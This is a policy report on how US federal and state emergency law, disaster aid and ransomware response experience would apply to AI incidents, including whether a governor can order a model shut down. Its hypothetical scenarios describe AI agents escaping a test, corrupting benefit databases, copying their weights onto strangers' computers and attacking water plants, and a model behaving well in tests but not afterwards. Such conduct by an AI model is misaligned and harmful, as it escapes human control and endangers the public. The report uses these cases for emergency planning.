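FEMA's main measure of damage for a major disaster is a dollar amount per resident. It counts costs that would qualify for Public Assistance, the programme that pays for emergency work and for repairs to public buildings and some nonprofit ones. For disasters declared from 1 October 2026, the statewide figure is $2.01, according to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026). California had 39,538,223 residents at the 2020 census, so its threshold is:

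$2.01 × 39,538,223 = about $79.5 million

Suppose an AI agent corrupts the databases that California uses to pay food and unemployment benefits, and the payments stop for two weeks. The amounts below are invented, and the last column is based on FEMA's usual rules.

| Loss | Amount | Would it count towards the $79.5 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits that arrive two weeks late | $600 million | No. The state owed this money anyway. |
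| Sales lost by grocery shops | $150 million | No. These are private losses. |
| Emergency food and shelter | $25 million | Probably, because it protects health and safety. |
| Overtime for staff who process claims by hand | $15 million | Perhaps. FEMA might treat it as an ordinary operating cost. |
| Contractors who rebuild the databases | $40 million | Doubtful. Nothing physical broke, and an insurer or the supplier might pay. |

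The outage costs $830 million, but probably only $25 million of that would count, which is less than a third of the threshold. If FEMA accepted both of the uncertain items, the total would be $80 million and California would just exceed the threshold. The request would probably still fail, because the outage is not a natural catastrophe, fire, flood or explosion.

California would do better to ask for an emergency declaration, which has no fixed damage threshold. If the president agreed and lifted the $5 million cap, the federal government would normally pay 75% of the eligible costs, or about $19 million for the food and shelter. FEMA can recommend a higher share, up to 90%, after extraordinarily expensive disasters, but its *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026) sets the threshold for that at $189 per resident, or about $7.5 billion for California.

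Families who had missed a rent payment would get little help from the disaster programmes for individuals, which mostly cover damaged homes and the needs that follow from a declared disaster. Their best hope would be for the state to restart the payments, by hand if necessary.

### Federal help without a declaration

FEMA can coordinate a federal response even if the president makes no declaration. The Congressional Research Service cites 11 deployments without a declaration in 2022 and 2023. Under a 2003 presidential directive, the secretary of homeland security must coordinate federal resources if an emergency overwhelms state and local authorities and they ask for help. A 2016 directive lets the president name a lead agency for the response, or the agencies involved agree on one. FEMA can then lend that agency its planners and managers, generally in return for payment.

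This gives a state people to work with but no general right to have its costs repaid. In summer 1980, President Carter denied Missouri's request for a declaration over a deadly heat wave. He still told FEMA to coordinate the federal response, and other agencies used their own programmes to pay for fans, air conditioners and utility bills.

FEMA's preparations for the year 2000 are closer to what an AI incident would require. Programmers had long shortened years to two digits, and officials feared that computers everywhere would fail when "99" became "00". FEMA led a federal working group on emergency services, helped states plan for disruptions and wrote a supplement to the federal response plan. Planners worried that several systems might fail at once in different places, which could also happen in an AI incident. But they knew years ahead when the failures might happen, whereas nobody will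 know in advance when an AI model will get out of control.

The anthrax letters of 2001 are a less encouraging example. FEMA advised the US Capitol Police but had no formal authority to coordinate the response at the Capitol, and confusion about who was in charge slowed the work. The police board eventually hired an outside consultant as incident commander.

Federal agencies have mostly used their own powers to respond to large cyber incidents. When ransomware stopped the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the Department of Transportation relaxed the limits on truckers' working hours so they could deliver more fuel. After an attack on the payment company Change Healthcare in 2024, Medicare advanced more than $3 billion to hospitals, doctors and other providers. Neither attack led to a Stafford Act declaration. This approach works when an agency already has a suitable programme. In the California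 example, the agencies that fund food and unemployment benefits might be more useful than FEMA.

### The Cyber Response and Recovery Fund

Congress created a separate fund for serious cyber incidents in November 2021. It avoids the Stafford Act's definitions and doesn't require physical damage. According to the U.S. Code, the secretary of homeland security can open the fund by declaring a "significant incident", after consulting the national cyber director. Two conditions apply:

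- The incident has happened or is about to happen, and is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, or the public's confidence, civil liberties, health or safety.
- Other available resources are probably not enough to deal with it.

The secretary has to make this decision personally and publish it within 72 hours. A declaration lasts up to 120 days and can be renewed. CISA then coordinates the technical response, and the fund can pay for experts to analyse malicious code, protect networks and search them for intruders. It can also give states grants for replacement hardware and software and for contract technicians.

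In the California outage, the fund could therefore pay to rebuild the databases, the item FEMA would be most likely to reject. It could not pay the missing benefits. It would also be poorly suited to a case where an AI tool made bad decisions, because the law defines an incident as something that endangers information or computer systems without lawful authority, or breaks the law or security rules. A governor can ask the secretary to act, but the statute contains no formal procedure for this.

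Budget records suggest that the fund had never paid for a response by the end of September 2025. OMB (2025), the White House budget office, carried all $19.95 million of the 2023 instalment into the next fiscal year. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025) lists the same figure for the 2022 and 2024 instalments. It also lists $20 million for 2026, the last of five yearly instalments that Congress approved in 2021. The five instalments total about $100 million for the whole country, only about a quarter more than the damage California alone would have to show for a major disaster declaration.

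That would pay for a lot of technical help in one state but not for long repairs in all fifty. The power to use the fund also expires on 15 November 2028, according to the U.S. Code. Congress should renew it well before then and add a way for governors to request a declaration.

### What has changed since 2025

On 18 March 2025, Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy for state and local governments, and even individuals, to take the lead in preparing for disasters. It called for a national resilience strategy and a register of "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure. It also told officials to move infrastructure policy from an "all-hazards" approach, which prepares for emergencies of every kind, to one based on specific risks. This change could leave out AI accidents, since a model's escape during a test is neither a natural risk nor necessarily a malign one.

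The FEMA Review Council, which Trump set up to rethink the agency, approved its final report on 7 May 2026. The report's proposals would raise FEMA's damage threshold from the $1.94 per resident then in force to $2.99, according to the American Planning Association's *Here's How FEMA Could Change*. California's threshold would rise from $79.5 million to about $118 million. The Council's own analysis, which the Association cites, found that 29% of past disasters would have missed the new threshold.

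States would get their money faster, though. WTOP's *Trump appointed FEMA Review Council proposes sweeping changes to federal disaster support* (2026) describes paying states directly within 30 days, instead of repaying them after they finish the work, as happens now. Measurements such as wind speed, flood depth or earthquake magnitude would trigger the payments automatically. No such measurement exists for an AI incident. Even the number of systems affected is a poor guide to the harm, since an agent could take over a thousand servers and do nothing with them, or stop a state's payments by altering a single table. If this became the only way to get aid, states couldn't get it for an AI incident, however much the incident cost them.

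The Council would also replace several kinds of help for individuals with one payment to people whose homes have become uninhabitable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026). Families who had lost benefits but whose homes were still habitable would not receive it.

Little of this had taken effect by late November 2026. The administration can change the damage criteria itself, but many of the changes to grants would probably need new legislation. FEMA's October increase to $2.01 was an ordinary adjustment for inflation. A House committee had advanced the bipartisan FEMA Act in 2025, but Newhouse's *FEMA overhaul proposal spotlighted by bipartisan lawmakers* (2026) reported that supporters were still arguing for it at a hearing in July. Baker Donelson's *FEMA Review Council's Final Report Fuels Legislative Momentum for the FEMA Act* notes that the bill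 has no equivalent of the automatic payments, and that neither plan would limit the president's discretion. News From The States' *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes* (2026) reported that FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, promised a House panel significant changes on 19 November but gave no details.

Staffing and grants have changed more. Kristi Noem cut FEMA's staff and spending as secretary of homeland security before Trump fired her in March 2026. News From The States' *FEMA is off the chopping block* (2026) reports that the agency has since begun filling positions and restoring programmes. But FEMA has said that states must follow Trump's voting and immigration policies to qualify for homeland security grants, and a group of states and cities has sued. These grants pay for much of what a state does between disasters. ProPublica found that federal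 money makes up more than 90% of the operating budget of Wyoming's emergency agency and 82% of North Carolina's.

### Denied requests

An Associated Press analysis found that Trump has taken longer to approve disaster aid and has disproportionately denied requests from Democratic-led states (Scripps News, *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says*, 2026). A Politico analysis from March, cited by News From The States, found that he had approved 89% of requests from Republican-led states and 23% of those from Democratic-led ones. California, New York and Illinois, the three states that require AI incident reports, all have Democratic governors.

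Party affiliation may not explain all of the gap. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under President Obama, told the same outlet that many of the rejected requests were for snow removal, which the administration thinks states should pay for, and that many snowy states are represented by Democrats. He said he had not seen Trump deny aid for a catastrophic disaster. He thinks the administration is applying a higher threshold to smaller disasters without formally changing the numbers.

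Fugate's explanation is only slightly more comforting for AI incidents. Most so far have been small, and one with no visible damage would be the sort of judgment call he says the administration now tends to refuse. Lynn Budd, who heads Wyoming's homeland security office and the national association of state emergency directors, said states never learn why a request failed. As a result, they can't easily write a better one next time.

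### Should states pay more?

It is reasonable to ask states to bear more of the burden. They know their own rivers, roads and buildings better than the federal government does, and a state that expects federal money after every disaster has less reason to spend its own beforehand. FEMA and GAO have concluded that the current damage threshold is too low. Fugate, who says he is no great fan of the administration, notes that both parties have long discussed moving costs back to the states.

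States can also reduce the damage from some AI incidents. If California kept a tested way to pay benefits without its main databases, the two-week outage might last two days. Federal aid that covered every failed computer system could reward states that bought cheap software and kept no backups.

But the argument from local knowledge is weak for AI. Wyoming officials know where the state's rivers flood, but they have no special knowledge of a model trained in California and running on servers in Virginia. Most states also couldn't afford to keep people who can investigate such a model. A small agency like Wyoming's would have trouble recruiting a specialist it might need once in ten years, and even more trouble keeping one. It makes more sense for the federal government to employ these specialists and send them where they are needed.

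Money is a problem even for familiar disasters. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) expects a reduction in federal aid to have major consequences for state budgets. Tennessee's governor requested $100 million for a fund to help communities that don't qualify for federal aid, and lawmakers approved $44.2 million. Budd said other states are considering similar funds but need time to build them.

The best division would have states pay for backups, manual procedures and the first days of a response, while the federal government supplied rare technical skills and helped with the largest bills. Raising the threshold for federal aid after ordinary storms would fit this division, but cutting the grants that pay state planners would conflict with it, because those planners would arrange the backups.

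### What state AI plans should include

Some states have started to plan. In addition to the orders Newsom and Spanberger issued in 2026, a 2024 California law requires Cal OES to analyse how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including threats that might cause mass casualties.

Exercises have covered narrower problems. Before the 2024 election, Arizona's secretary of state had election officials practise responding to AI-made fakes, including fakes of himself. In 2024, CISA ran two exercises on AI security incidents with companies and federal agencies, which helped it write its playbook on sharing information about such incidents. A state emergency office also needs to practise for an incident in which its own systems fail and neighbouring states have the same problem.

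Such an exercise should include the finance staff. They could draft an emergency request that describes the danger to health and safety instead of the damage to software, and could record the costs of overtime, food and contractors separately, starting on the first day. At the same time, the governor's office could practise asking the secretary of homeland security to open the cyber fund. The state should also have enough money of its own to continue its response for several weeks in case both requests are denied.

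## What did states do when ransomware shut down public services?

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand money for the key. Many attackers also steal copies of the files and threaten to publish them. When these attacks have disabled public bodies, governors have mostly responded with the powers they use for floods and fires, issuing emergency orders and sending National Guard computer specialists. Services took between a week and several months to return.

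### Colorado's transport department, 2018

In February 2018, an employee of Colorado's technology office set up a temporary server for the state's Department of Transportation. Because the server was only for a test, the employee skipped the usual security controls. Attackers found it the same day and got in after about 40,000 password guesses, according to The Colorado Sun (2020). On 21 February, ransomware called SamSam began spreading through the department's network.

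In *Lessons in Resiliency*, Michael Willis, who ran the state's Office of Emergency Management, lists 1,274 laptops, 427 desktop computers, 339 servers and all the department's internet phones among the losses. Traffic cameras and alerts were on a separate network and kept working, but the department lost the systems it used to pay staff and suppliers about $100 million a month.

Debbi Blyth, the state's chief information security officer, refused to pay the ransom because the state had backups that the attackers could not reach. Her team restored the network in a week and went home on 28 February believing they had defeated the attack. SamSam returned the next morning because the attackers had left other tools on the machines and the team had looked only for SamSam.

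Blyth then called the emergency office, and Governor John Hickenlooper declared an emergency, the first of its kind according to the National Governors Association (2019). About six Guard specialists arrived the next day. The FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA also sent people, and at the peak about 130 people a day worked to contain the malware. They had it under control by 6 March, and the Guard left three days later. The department had 80% of its systems back 31 days after the attack. The Colorado Sun puts the cost at $1.7 million, while *What Colorado learned from treating a cyberattack like a disaster* (McNeil, 2019) puts it at $1.5 million.

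Before the declaration, Blyth's staff had worked 18-hour days and lived on pizza. The emergency office organised meals and bottled water, and had everyone badge in and out so it knew who was in the building. Blyth said of the office, "I wished I had called them a week sooner."

### Louisiana and Texas, 2019

Louisiana's governor, John Bel Edwards, declared a statewide emergency on 24 July 2019 after cyberattacks on three school systems in the north of the state. The Sabine Parish system had been without some of its technology, including its central office phones, since the previous Sunday. The declaration directed every state agency and local government to cooperate, according to SDM Magazine's *Louisiana Declares State of Emergency Over Three Cyberattacks in School Districts*. EdScoop reported that it also put the state's emergency office in charge, and that specialists from the National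 Guard, the state police, the technology office and Louisiana State University responded to the attacks. The emergency office coordinated with the FBI.

The attack eventually infected five districts. Officials' quick response may have spared more than half a dozen others, according to i360Gov's *How Louisiana Responded to Its Recent Ransomware Attacks*. Edwards signed another emergency order that November after a further attack.

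Texas faced a wider attack three weeks after Louisiana's July declaration. On 16 August 2019, ransomware hit 23 local governments at once through the company that managed their computers. The first report reached the state's technology agency, the Department of Information Resources, at 8:36 a.m. When the agency learned that the attack had reached a city's water system, it asked the governor's office for a disaster declaration. Governor Greg Abbott issued one that morning, and by noon the state's disaster operations centre was running.

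He could do this because a 2017 law had extended his disaster powers to cyberattacks. Todd Kimbriel, the state's chief information officer, said the state could not have activated the centre without a declaration, according to StateScoop's *How Texas used its disaster playbook after a huge ransomware attack*. The Legislature had also told the technology agency to write a cyber response plan, and the agency had practised it with the emergency office, the state police and the state's military department.

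The technology agency led the response, and the emergency office ran the operations centre and talked to local officials, who already knew its staff from earlier hurricane responses. By the fourth day, response teams had visited every site, including one more than ten hours' travel away. The Guard specialists assessed damage, recovered data from backups and regained control of locked systems. Researchers at Texas A&M University analysed the malware with the FBI.

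All 23 local governments had reopened within a week, according to the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas-Sized Attack Gets Texas-Sized Response* (2020). Nobody paid the $2.5 million ransom, and the state spent about a tenth of that amount. The agency wrote the account as an award entry, so it emphasizes what went well. Its cost figure also covers only the state's response, and many of the local governments still had to rebuild or replace damaged systems after they reopened.

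### St. Paul and Nevada, 2025

In St. Paul, Minnesota's capital, security software detected attackers before they could encrypt much. It flagged suspicious activity on a backup server at the water utility on 25 July 2025, and the city hired an outside response firm the next day. When the attackers tried to encrypt servers on 28 July, the city shut down its whole network to stop them. That shutdown caused much of the service loss residents experienced over the following weeks.

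Mayor Melvin Carter of Saint Paul declared a local emergency on 29 July, and Governor Tim Walz sent the National Guard the same day. Walz (2025) wrote in *Emergency Executive Order 25-08* that the attack had exceeded "both internal and commercial response capabilities". Jaime Wascalus, the incident commander, ran the city's response from its emergency operations centre. The FBI led the criminal investigation, and CISA supplied intelligence on how this kind of ransomware worked. Minnesota's fusion centre shared technical warning signs from the attack with the rest of the state.

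Thirty-four National Guard members stayed in Saint Paul for 17 days. According to the City of Saint Paul's *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025), they helped install security software on thousands of machines and run a three-day event where more than 3,000 employees reset their passwords in person.

The city reported that it answered 911 calls without interruption and paid its staff on time. But police and fire vehicles lost their normal computer link to the dispatch system, and a team from several agencies had to build a backup. The police computers took more than a week to meet the security requirements to reconnect.

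St. Paul also refused to pay. On 11 August, the attackers published about 43 gigabytes of data from a parks department drive, including personal information on 12,484 people. The city had restored 75% of its systems by 22 October, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout* (2025). The immediate response cost $2.5 million, including more than $2 million for outside services, according to Hoodline's *Cyber Shakedown Sticks St. Paul With $2.5 Million Cleanup Tab* (2026).

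Nevada discovered a ransomware attack on its state network in late August 2025 and closed state offices to visitors on August 25. Emergency calls still got through, but residents could not get driving licences and employers could not run background checks. The Governor's Technology Office worked with other agencies to restore the network. Recovery took nearly a month and cost at least $1.5 million, according to AP's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*. The state's cyber insurance covered $1.3 million. An outside security expert thought the total seemed low and might exclude the economic cost of the outage.

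Minnesota called on its National Guard again in April 2026, when ransomware led Winona County to take its systems offline. The county told MPR News that emergency services had continued without interruption (*Walz authorizes National Guard to help Winona County respond to cyberattack*, 2026), while the governor's order described the attack as impairing the county's ability to provide them. Both could be true, because an attack can impair emergency services without interrupting them, as happened with St. Paul's police cars.

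The table compares the five larger cases. Days run from the discovery of the attack.

| Case | What the attack hit | Who led the response | Governor's emergency order | Recovery | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, February 2018 | One state department | Technology office, then a joint command with the emergency office | After 8 days | 80% of systems after 31 days | $1.5–1.7 million |
| Louisiana, July 2019 | Five school districts | State emergency office | After about 3 days | – | – |
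| Texas, August 2019 | 23 local governments | State technology agency | Same day | All open after 7 days | About $250,000, state costs only |
| St. Paul, July 2025 | City network | City incident commander | After 4 days | 75% of systems after 89 days | $2.5 million |
| Nevada, August 2025 | State network | Governor's Technology Office | – | Nearly a month | At least $1.5 million |

Texas is weak evidence that a fast declaration brings a fast recovery, because the state was helping mostly small local governments, and reopening an office is easier than restoring three-quarters of a city's systems. Colorado offers better evidence because the same staff fought the same malware before and after the declaration. They failed to contain it in the week before they got help, then contained it within five days of getting help. New detection software was partly responsible, and staff tested it on infected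 machines before turning the rest back on.

### What helped

The emergency orders gave technology offices people they could not otherwise have had. Colorado's declaration also let the state borrow staff from other states under their mutual aid agreement, EMAC. The borrowed staff wiped and reinstalled infected computers while Colorado's own technicians rested. Willis lists this among the things he would do again.

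Having one person in charge mattered too. Dan Likarish, a cybersecurity professor who helped in Colorado, said Willis provided "direct authority". Louisiana gave command to its emergency office and Texas to its technology agency, and both arrangements seem to have worked. Which office leads probably matters less than whether everyone knows before an attack which one it will be.

Texas had also negotiated a contract in advance that let state and local governments call on a security company at agreed prices, with guaranteed response times and no retainer. The contractors had already passed background checks. Without such a contract, a small town would have to find a company, negotiate a price and vet the contractors while its water system was failing.

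The Guard's cyber teams now regularly take part in these responses. Governors asked for such help more than 40 times between 2018 and 2021, according to a report cited by StateScoop. Minnesota set up its team in 2017 and in 2023 added a group that trains regularly with the state's technology office and the FBI. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Why is the National Guard deployed for St. Paul cyberattack?* reports that St. Paul warned the team a day or two before formally asking for help, and that the team arrived within hours of the request. Much of the Guard members' work in these cases was routine, such as installing software, checking machines and filling in for exhausted colleagues so they could get a night's sleep.

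### What went wrong

Attackers entered Nevada's network on 14 May, when an employee downloaded a malicious copy of a tool that technicians often use. The state noticed more than three months later. Colorado had already bought software that might have stopped the SamSam ransomware from spreading, but was not due to install it at the transport department until the week after the attack.

Colorado also had a response plan, but its staff had not rehearsed it enough to use it with confidence. The plan did not define when a technical problem became an emergency, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Planning in place, availability of offline backups*, a summary of the state's own review. So the technology office struggled alone for eight days, although a team trained to organise large responses was available. Confusion continued after the emergency office arrived, because suppliers,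 federal agencies and several press officers all had to fit into the new command. Willis said he would have set up the command and defined each group's job sooner.

Colorado also kept its network maps on the network, so the ransomware encrypted them and technicians had to redraw them from memory. Under the transport department's disaster plan, staff were supposed to take their laptops to the health department's headquarters, which could have spread the infection to another agency. Two people set off with their laptops before anyone stopped them. One official told Willis that the plan was better suited to a physical disaster than a cyberattack.

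State aid arrived slowly in Minnesota. Walz approved $1.2 million for St. Paul in February 2026, more than six months after the attack. Local governments hit by floods the same week as the attack had their state disaster declaration by 3 October, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Open State Disaster Expense Report for February 2026* (2026). Mower County waited eight months after a June 2025 cyber incident for aid with an estimated $166,930 in costs. A city as large as St. Paul can cover such costs for half a year, but a small county facing that wait might hesitate to hire the experts it needs. Federal disaster money would be even less certain, given the Stafford Act's limits.

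### Would the same approach work for an AI incident?

An AI incident that shut down public services would resemble a ransomware attack in several ways. People who could not renew a licence or receive a benefit would need the service back, whatever the cause. Specialists would be at least as scarce, and whoever was responsible might again be beyond the state's reach. American prosecutors charged two Iranian men with the SamSam ransomware attacks in November 2018, and both were still free in early 2020.

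But an AI incident may come from a lawful company with a known address, a reputation to protect and staff who understand the system. Unlike a ransomware gang, the developer might willingly send engineers to help with repairs, and a state may have legal ways to compel it to help.

If the company responsible for an incident helps fix it, the state may not get a full explanation. Likarish complained that when an insurer sends in its technicians, the victim's own staff end up "off to the side" and may never learn what happened. An AI developer would have a stronger motive than an insurer to disclose little. A state should therefore assign at least one of its own staff to work alongside the developer's engineers, and require the engineers to preserve their logs before they change anything.

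Backups are a weaker remedy for AI incidents than for ransomware. Colorado's first recovery failed because tools the attackers had left behind were still active. An AI agent with stolen passwords could also make a recovery fail, and it could change its methods when the first one stopped working. Before restoring anything, technicians would have to cancel the agent's access, and the developer or the owner of the servers would have to stop the model. Willis's advice to "stop chasing the bad guy sooner" makes sense when the damage is done and the attacker can't reach the systems being rebuilt, but it would be dangerous if an AI agent still had access.

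Backups help even less when an agency's own AI tool has been making bad decisions. If the tool had been wrongly rejecting benefit claims since May, a copy of the database from July would contain two months of wrong decisions. Staff would have to find out when the errors began and then review the cases one by one.

Proving that a system is safe again could also take longer after an AI incident than after a ransomware attack. Other organisations stopped exchanging email with St. Paul until an outside firm signed a statement that the city's email was secure. A firm can search a network for known malware, but an AI model may behave well in a test and badly afterwards, so neighbouring agencies might reasonably refuse to reconnect for weeks.

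Mutual aid is the part of the ransomware response most likely to fail in a nationwide incident. Colorado could borrow technicians because other states were not under attack. The National Guard has 23 cyber units, fewer than half the number of states, and a governor whose own agencies needed help would be unlikely to lend one. Guard members also serve part-time, so calling them up could take specialists away from hospitals or power companies that needed them just as much.

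Texas gives some reason for hope. One supplier's customers in 23 places lost their systems at the same time, and the state did better by treating this as a single incident with one operations centre than it would have by leaving each town to cope alone. Knowledge is also easier to share than physical supplies. If engineers found out how to stop a faulty model in Ohio, the other 49 states could use the same instructions that afternoon. Manual repairs would still take time, as they did after the CrowdStrike failure.

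States should keep issuing emergency orders early, but base them on the service that has failed instead of the suspected cause. Texas acted when it learned that a water system was affected, without waiting to identify the attackers. A law that covers only "cyberattacks" might not apply if an AI system failed by itself, so legislatures should check the wording. The order should also specify who is in command, because a dispute between the technology and emergency offices would waste time in any outage.

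Advance contracts are even more useful for AI than for ransomware, because the state can sign them with the supplier of the system that might fail. A county that buys an AI tool for sorting emergency calls could require the supplier to provide an engineer within an hour, hand over logs and switch the tool off on request. The county should also keep a paper list of its AI systems and whom to call about each. The county would have no contract with a developer whose AI agent broke in from outside, so the state would need legal authority over that company to make the same demands.

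## Can a governor order an AI company to shut down a model?

A California governor could probably order a company based in the state to stop running a model that was putting Californians in serious danger. California has no law written for that purpose, so the governor would have to use general emergency powers. The order would stop only the copies that the company and its business partners control. In November 2026, Governor Newsom's administration proposed an explicit shutdown power, which would need a new law.

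### What California's emergency law allows

The California Emergency Services Act of 1970 lets the governor proclaim a state of emergency when there is a disaster or "extreme peril" to people and property in the state. The danger must exceed, or be likely to exceed, what any single city or county can handle. The act's examples include fire, flood, epidemic, riot and, since 2018, "cyberterrorism", and it also covers "other conditions". The governor can act when a city or county asks, or without a request after finding that local authorities cannot cope.

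Cyberterrorism covers an attack in which somebody uses a model as a weapon. The term doesn't fit an agent that escapes from a test well, because nobody intended terror, but "other conditions" probably covers that case. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger proclaimed an emergency over prison overcrowding in 2006, and a state appeals court upheld the proclamation two years later. If overcrowding that had built up for years in the state's own prisons can qualify, an AI agent that interferes with hospitals should too.

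Extreme peril is harder to show. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and the company stopped it without state help, so it probably would not have justified a proclamation.

Once an emergency is in force, the governor can:

- issue orders with the force of law, using all of the state's police power in the affected area
- direct every state agency
- suspend regulations and procedural laws that would slow the response
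- commandeer private property or personnel, as long as the state pays their reasonable value

Governors used the first kind of order to close businesses during the pandemic, and an order to shut down a model would rest on the same authority. The power to commandeer could also matter because, in theory, it would let the governor put a developer's engineers to work for the state for a few days.

Anyone who disobeys an emergency order commits a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in jail, or both. The fine would be negligible for a large frontier developer. If the company refused to comply, the attorney general would have to ask a court to enforce the order.

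The act sets no time limit on an emergency. The governor must end it as soon as conditions allow, and the Legislature can end it by passing a resolution. Newsom's COVID-19 emergency lasted almost three years.

### How Texas differs

Texas, which hosts many large data centres, has a law that fits AI accidents better. The Texas Disaster Act lists a "cybersecurity event" as an example of a disaster, with no mention of terrorism. It covers imminent threats as well as damage that has already happened. Governor Greg Abbott used the act to close bars in June 2020. Like California's governor, he can commandeer private property if the state pays for it.

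A Texas declaration expires after 30 days unless the governor renews it. The legislature can end it sooner, but it normally meets for only 140 days every two years and cannot call itself back into session, so for most of that time it is unlikely to end a declaration.

### Would courts uphold a shutdown order?

Courts heard many challenges to emergency orders during the pandemic. In California, Assembly members James Gallagher and Kevin Kiley argued that Governor Gavin Newsom could not change election rules by emergency order, and a trial judge agreed. An appeals court reversed her decision in *Newsom v. Superior Court* (2021), holding that the Emergency Services Act lets a governor make rules with the force of law. The court found this constitutional partly because the governor must end the emergency as soon as possible and the Legislature can end it at any time. In 2024, another appeals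 court ruled against Ghost Golf, an indoor mini-golf business in Fresno that had challenged the state's closure rules.

Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, lost in October 2020, when the state's Supreme Court held unanimously that a 1976 law did not let her extend the emergency past 30 April without the legislature's approval. The court also voted four to three to strike down a 1945 law that set no time limit, because it gave the governor too much of the legislature's power. A California governor is in a stronger legal position, but would still be wise to limit a shutdown order to a short period and publish as much of the evidence as security allowed.

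The company might also object that it didn't get a hearing before the shutdown. Courts have long accepted that the hearing can come afterwards when the danger is urgent. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court let city inspectors seize and destroy poultry they considered rotten without first giving its owner a hearing, even though destroying food, unlike shutting down a model, can't be reversed.

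### Would the state have to pay?

The state would have to pay for any engineers or servers it commandeered, but probably not for a short shutdown. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the governor's temporary closure of businesses was not a taking of their property that required compensation. California courts have also ruled against owners in emergencies. In the 1980s, one refused to make the state pay for car paint damaged when aircraft sprayed insecticide against fruit flies.

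A shutdown that lasted for months would be more likely to require the state to compensate the company. Courts would weigh the company's losses, its investors' reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. The company would have its strongest claim if the state ordered it to delete the model's weights, because that would destroy something that cost a great deal to make. Even then, the state could cite *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down diseased cedar trees, without paying for them, to save nearby apple orchards. But investigators may need the weights in the first days of an incident, so there is seldom a good reason to delete them then.

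### Is a model protected speech?

American courts treat computer code as speech for some purposes. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But a year later, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Courts are less settled on whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

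An order to shut down a model would be easier to defend under the First Amendment if the governor based it on what the model had done rather than on the text it had produced. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment allowed New York officials to close a bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. An order to stop a model whose agents were breaking into hospitals would be similar. It would be harder to defend an order issued because a model explained how to make a pathogen, since the danger would come from the words themselves.

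In January 2025, the Supreme Court also upheld a federal law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, even though millions of people used the app for speech. But Congress had passed that law after a long investigation and for reasons of national security, where courts give the federal government more latitude than they would give a governor acting quickly.

The pandemic cases also show that the First Amendment still applies in an emergency. In 2021, the Supreme Court blocked California's ban on indoor worship, and later its limits on prayer meetings in private homes, because the state had treated comparable secular activities more leniently. Although those cases were about religion, an order against one company's model would look suspicious if the governor ignored a rival's model doing the same thing.

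### Computers in other states

Courts have long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden trade between states too heavily. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California law against selling pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from elsewhere, so the law changed how farmers in other states raised pigs. The Supreme Court upheld the law and rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it has large effects outside the state.

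This would help California defend an order to stop offering a model to customers in the state. Such an order resembles a rule about which pork a shop in Los Angeles may sell. An order to switch the model off everywhere is harder to defend, because it would also stop a company in Texas from serving a customer in Ohio. In a 2015 case about royalties for artists, the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that California could not regulate art sales wholly outside the state, even when the seller lived in California. *Ross* may have weakened that decision, but it did not overrule it.

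An order to block Californians' access to the model would be the easiest to defend but the least useful against a runaway agent, because an agent running in Texas could still attack a water plant in Fresno. The governor's best argument for a wider order would be that the people controlling the model work in California and that its attacks are harming people there.

### An order served in San Francisco

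Imagine that AI agents have escaped from a test at a San Francisco company and are disabling pumps at water plants in three California counties. The company runs the agents' model on rented servers in Texas and Ireland. Two cloud companies based in Washington State hold copies of the model and sell access to them. The agents have also copied it onto strangers' computers, and the company published the weights of an older version a year ago.

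The governor should proclaim the emergency for the whole state. The police power applies only in the area the proclamation covers, so a proclamation limited to the three counties might not reach the company's office. State officials would then hand the order to the company's managers.

| Where the model is | Whom California could serve | What would probably stop | What could go on running |
|---|---|---|---|
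| Company's rented servers in Texas | The company, in San Francisco | The model, if engineers switch it off remotely | Everything, if the company refuses |
| Company's rented servers in Ireland | The company, in San Francisco | The same | The same |
| Cloud companies' copies | Their California offices or legal agents | Access for customers in California | Access for customers elsewhere, unless the cloud companies or the developer agree to stop it |
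| Strangers' computers | Owners in California, if anyone can find them | Copies on machines the owners disconnect | Copies in other states and countries |
| Published older version | Hosting sites with a presence in California | Some new downloads | Every copy that people already have |

The location of the servers matters mainly if the company refuses to shut down the model, because an engineer in San Francisco can turn off a machine in Dublin. A California court could fine the company for contempt, but California police have no authority in a Texas data centre. Texas courts must honour a final judgment from a California court, but getting one could take months. It would be quicker for California's governor to call Texas Governor Greg Abbott, who has emergency powers over the building.

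Switching off the model would stall most of its agents, because an agent normally sends a request to the model each time it chooses its next step. But malicious programs the agents had already installed could keep running, and the passwords they had stolen would still work. The water plants themselves would have to find those programs and change the passwords.

No order can recall a model whose weights anyone can download. Hosting sites could remove it, which would slow its spread a little, but people who already had copies could still run them or pass them on. A stolen model is in much the same position. In both cases, the state's emergency powers are more useful for protecting likely targets than for pursuing the model. A governor could, for example, order agencies to disconnect vulnerable systems.

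### Newsom's September order

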